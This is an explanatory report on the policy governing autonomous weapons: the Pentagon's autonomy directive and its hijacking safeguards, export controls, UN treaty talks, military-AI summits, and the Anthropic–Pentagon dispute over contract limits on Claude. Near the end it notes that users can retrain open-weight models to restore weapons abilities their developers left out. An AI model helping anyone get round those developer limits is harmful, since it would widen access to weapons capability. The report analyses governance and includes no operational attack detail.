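The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* has covered hijacking since its first version. The 2012 version required safeguards suited to the possible consequences of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version instead refers to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This wording is broader because it also covers an enemy corrupting a weapon that its owner still appears to control.

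The 2023 version of the directive requires tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. AI in weapons must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. After a weapon enters service, its owner must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require retesting its resistance to interference. The directive does not prescribe particular protections, such as varied software or joint approval, so how well a weapon is protected depends largely on what the reviewers consider adequate.

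Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets requires a new review. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from this review if they attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing rules would still apply. Congress has passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

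The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover a decision-support system that recommends targets. An enemy who altered such a system could cause a strike without touching a weapon. The Pentagon would close this gap if it accepted CSIS's argument that targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right.

The June memorandum set an early September deadline for the next update and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since.

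Supporters and critics disagree about how much the revision matters. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the previous update, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That is a good reason to expect weapons that usually work, but a weaker reason to expect secure ones, since commanders see when a weapon fails in training but may never notice a hidden intruder.

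The directive permits autonomous weapons and does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that under it one "has always been in the loop". It binds only the American military, so it can make American weapons harder to hijack but cannot restrain foreign armies or armed groups. It leaves sales abroad to the Pentagon's existing rules on sharing technology.

### Export controls

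The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement set up by the G7 countries in 1987. Its members, now 35, have a strong presumption against exporting rockets or drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more freedom to export many parts and long-range drones that carry less. A small front-line drone with a range of 20 kilometres falls well below these limits, which are the same whether or not a weapon selects its own targets.

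The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members, covers a wider range of conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Its lists include military drones, software specially designed for military equipment, and some civilian drones that can fly for a long time beyond their operator's sight. Members agree on the lists, but each decides for itself whether to allow a particular sale.

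Autonomy software and drone parts can both escape these controls. The Wassenaar lists generally exempt software that is already public or that anyone can buy from a shop. A vision model made for delivery drones is not specially designed for a weapon, and someone can adapt it for one after export. Many of the cameras and small computers in Russian drones are ordinary products that fall below the lists' technical limits. Governments can still ban their sale to Russia through sanctions, but a trader in a third country may buy them legally and send them on.

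Both arrangements operate by consensus, so Russia, a member of both, can block new controls. Neither includes China or Iran. Turkey belongs to both, but Turkish Kargu drones reached armed groups in Libya despite a UN embargo.

Two American decisions in 2025 loosened export controls. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw a rule before companies had to comply with it. The rule required licences to export the most advanced closed AI models. It would have done little to limit autonomous weapons, because it exempted open-weight models and a drone's recognition model is far smaller than the models it covered. In September, the United States announced that it would review exports of large military drones more like exports of crewed aircraft than exports of missiles. This makes advanced drones easier to sell abroad, which could reduce buyers' dependence on Chinese suppliers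 but also puts more of these drones in foreign hands.

The June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to partner with AI companies to protect the companies' technology, including against copying by distillation. This may help keep the most advanced models from rivals for longer, but it can't recover models that people have already downloaded.

Export controls work best for specialised weapons with few makers, such as drones that fly alongside fighter aircraft. They can also make ordinary parts more expensive and harder to get in bulk, which can hinder a group that wants thousands of drones. The controls do little to stop a group that needs only 20. Unlike a treaty, they can affect a buyer who ignores the law, but only if enough sellers cooperate.

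### The UN talks

In 2019 the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, the risk that terrorist groups will get the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. This is evidence that governments recognised these risks early. But a government can follow the principle by considering a risk and then accepting it, and the principle is about new weapons rather than those already in service.

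The group meets under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons and had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe growing support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restricting all others. The draft has sections on definitions, the application of the law, prohibitions, other ways to ensure compliance, and accountability. It mainly covers lawful use by armies, so any rules against hijacking would have to be included as a way to ensure lawful use.

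The outcome of some disputes over wording would determine which weapons a treaty covers. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most others wanted to remove it, partly because keeping it might leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Other states thought selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could make the treaty too narrow.

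Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan considered such control an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United States considered it only a useful way to comply with that law. Because the phrase would permit different levels of control in different situations, a government could cite it to defend almost any arrangement unless the treaty gave examples.

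In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, while others thought existing law was enough. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the experts were to finish in September 2026 and that a review conference that November was to decide what to do with the draft. This forum requires consensus, so any major military power can veto a strong treaty there.

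Supporters could instead go to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. In May 2025, 96 states attended General Assembly consultations, which allowed more discussion of subjects such as proliferation to non-state actors. The Assembly passed its third resolution on autonomous weapons that December. A treaty reached this way might be stronger, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

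A treaty would not directly affect terrorist groups or governments that ignore it, but it could reduce their access to autonomous weapons if its members made fewer of these weapons, guarded them better and refused to sell them. How much this helped would depend on whether the main producers joined.

### The Spanish summit and the US–China talks

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its non-binding agreement, *Pathways to Action*, according to Hiebert. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign it. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had supported the previous summit's document in 2024. China declined to support that document, though it had endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023.

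The 2026 agreement drew on a report by an international commission, which recommended keeping humans responsible for a system from design through use and creating a permanent forum on military AI. It also recommended that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. Shared standards and contacts between specialists could help the signatories secure their weapons. But countries that have not signed make many of the weapons that could spread, so the agreement will probably affect proliferation less than the signatories' own practice.

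Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even if both governments keep to these statements, a person can be "involved" merely by approving a long list of targets. Neither statement covers hacking or the sale of autonomous weapons to others.

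### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from working with military contractors, and set a six-month deadline for removing its models from Pentagon systems.

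Anthropic did not want to license Claude for autonomous weapons until its models were reliable enough to ensure that the weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. A defence official later told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

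Both sides have a reasonable case. A supplier may know better than a commander how its model fails, and a lawful use can still be unwise. But voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and an army can't plan around a tool that its supplier might withdraw during a war. Anthropic's condition was also very demanding if it meant that a weapon must never make a mistake, since people don't meet that standard either.

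The June memorandum settled the question in the Pentagon's favour as a matter of policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A supplier can therefore no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out.

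This rule has a security benefit. If a supplier can switch off or alter a military system, an enemy who breaks into the supplier may be able to do the same. But the rule removes an outside check on misuse by the government. Agencies could keep that check without giving the supplier that power, for example by requiring it to report dangerous faults to an independent body.

The dispute also showed that one company can achieve little by refusing. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, and Elon Musk's xAI also began supplying its model Grok. American forces reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran within hours of the ban, because it was part of the Maven decision-support system. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University quoted by Hiebert, warned that rewarding the first company to drop its limits starts "a race to the bottom".

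### What other suppliers can block

OpenAI agreed to work for the Pentagon but provides its models only through the cloud, so the military can't install them on a drone. Its national security chief argued that this keeps the models out of autonomous weapons, which need to run their models locally. The barrier is sensible where jamming makes a constant connection impossible, but a cloud model can still recommend targets. Claude's reported use in Maven shows how useful a model can be to an attack without being on board a weapon.

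AI companies can also block prohibited users, as Anthropic did with the rocket developers in Yemen. A ban takes the tool away even from users who ignore the law, and it probably hinders small groups without expert programmers the most. Bans work only if the company recognises what the user is doing, which is difficult because flight software for a delivery drone looks much like flight software for a bomb.

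Banning a user can't take away what they have already built, such as the Yemeni group's offline toolkit, and other groups can use an open-weight model from the start. Developers of open-weight models can refuse to train them for weapons work or leave some abilities out, but users can often add those abilities back with further training. Developers can also delay releasing a model that is unusually good at weapons work, which would give weapon owners more time to repair their systems.
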